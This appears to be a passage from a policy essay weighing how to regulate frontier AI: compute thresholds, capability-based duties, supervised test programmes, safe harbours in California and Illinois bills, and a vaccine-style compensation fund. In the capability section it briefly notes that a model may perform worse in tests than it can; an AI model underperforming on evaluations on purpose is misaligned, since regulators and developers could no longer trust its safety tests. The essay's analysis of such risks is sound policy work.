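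If rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a university can experiment with small models without seeking legal advice. But a developer can avoid the rules by training a model just below the threshold, or by using a large model's answers to train a smaller one in many of the same skills. Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the rules would then cover more harmless projects.

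Basing duties on capability comes closer to what Newsom wanted. The safeguards a model needs would depend on whether it could, for example, break into a bank, rather than on how expensive it was. The developer avoids pointless work, but the public has to rely on the developer's tests. A company could test half-heartedly or put off testing until after an important deadline. A model may also perform worse in tests than it can. Outside testers can reduce these problems if they have enough time and access.

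The test itself still has to be safe, so some duties should not depend on its result. Any developer, whatever its size, could reasonably be required to check the internet connection and monitor the run when it gives agents hacking tasks. Those precautions cost little compared with a full safety framework, and a small firm that could not afford them should not run the test.

### Supervised test programmes

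Regulators can also let companies experiment under supervision, in programmes often called regulatory sandboxes. These are unrelated to the isolated computers in which OpenAI ran its agents. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up these programmes and to give small European firms priority. A company agrees a plan with officials, who advise it on the rules. If it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

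Britain's financial regulator has run a similar programme since 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after joining. Investors may have valued the reduced uncertainty, but the regulator also picked promising firms, which makes the programme's effect harder to isolate.

The programme weakens deterrence somewhat but lets officials see problems early. A company could abuse the programme by enrolling its safest product and advertising the regulator's involvement while running dangerous tests outside it. Officials who have worked with a company for months may also become reluctant to criticise it. For frontier AI, the programme would be most useful if it covered tests of hacking ability, which companies now supervise themselves.

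### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from some legal claims if it meets a stated standard. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices. In one version, if someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the person suing could have tried to prove otherwise.

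If certification gave developers some legal protection, they would know in advance what courts expected of them. This could help small firms most, since they cannot afford years of litigation to find out. Victims would have a harder case to prove, usually without access to the developer's records, and certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. A company could also certify the version of a model that it sells, then use the certificate to defend its testing of a version without filters. The protection should therefore cover only the model, safeguards and use that the certifier examined, and a developer that hides a known problem should lose it.

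SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would shield a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish safety and transparency documents and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was only careless could still be protected.

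The bill would remove the fear of a ruinous judgment, but perversely, a careless developer that caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. Developers would be protected most where insurance and their own assets are least likely to cover the loss, and victims would get no compensation fund in exchange. A company could also qualify for this protection by publishing a weak plan. There is a good case for making liability more predictable, but this bill would do so by leaving victims to bear the largest losses.

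### The vaccine compensation scheme

American vaccine makers received protection on better terms for victims. In the early 1980s lawsuits drove several companies out of the market, and officials feared shortages of childhood vaccines. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax on vaccines pays for it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. If a listed injury appears within a set time, officials presume that the vaccine caused it.

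The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and it may also have encouraged research. The economist Amy Finkelstein, cited by Galasso and Luo, studied three policies, including this one, that raised the expected profits from vaccines. She linked the three policies to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines, but her estimate does not isolate the effect of limiting lawsuits.

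Victims gave up a lot in return. Congress capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, a limit it has never raised. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Critics argue that this gives manufacturers less reason to improve old vaccines, although federal regulators still license each vaccine and can withdraw it.

An AI fund could pay for many ordinary losses. At the companies' current revenue, a 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $108 million a year. That would do little after a catastrophe, which would require something closer to the nuclear industry's shared fund. AI also causes more varied harm than vaccines, so officials could not rely on a short list of injuries. They would need developers' logs to establish what happened, and a developer could keep its contributions low by failing to look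 for victims. A flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same rate, so the fund should be able to recover its payments from a developer that was reckless or concealed a breach.

Such a fund would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because it could compensate victims without making the original developer pay for harm caused by changes it could not prevent. Developers that give their models away may have no sales to tax, so a charge on the computing power used in training, with an exemption for small research projects, would suit them better.
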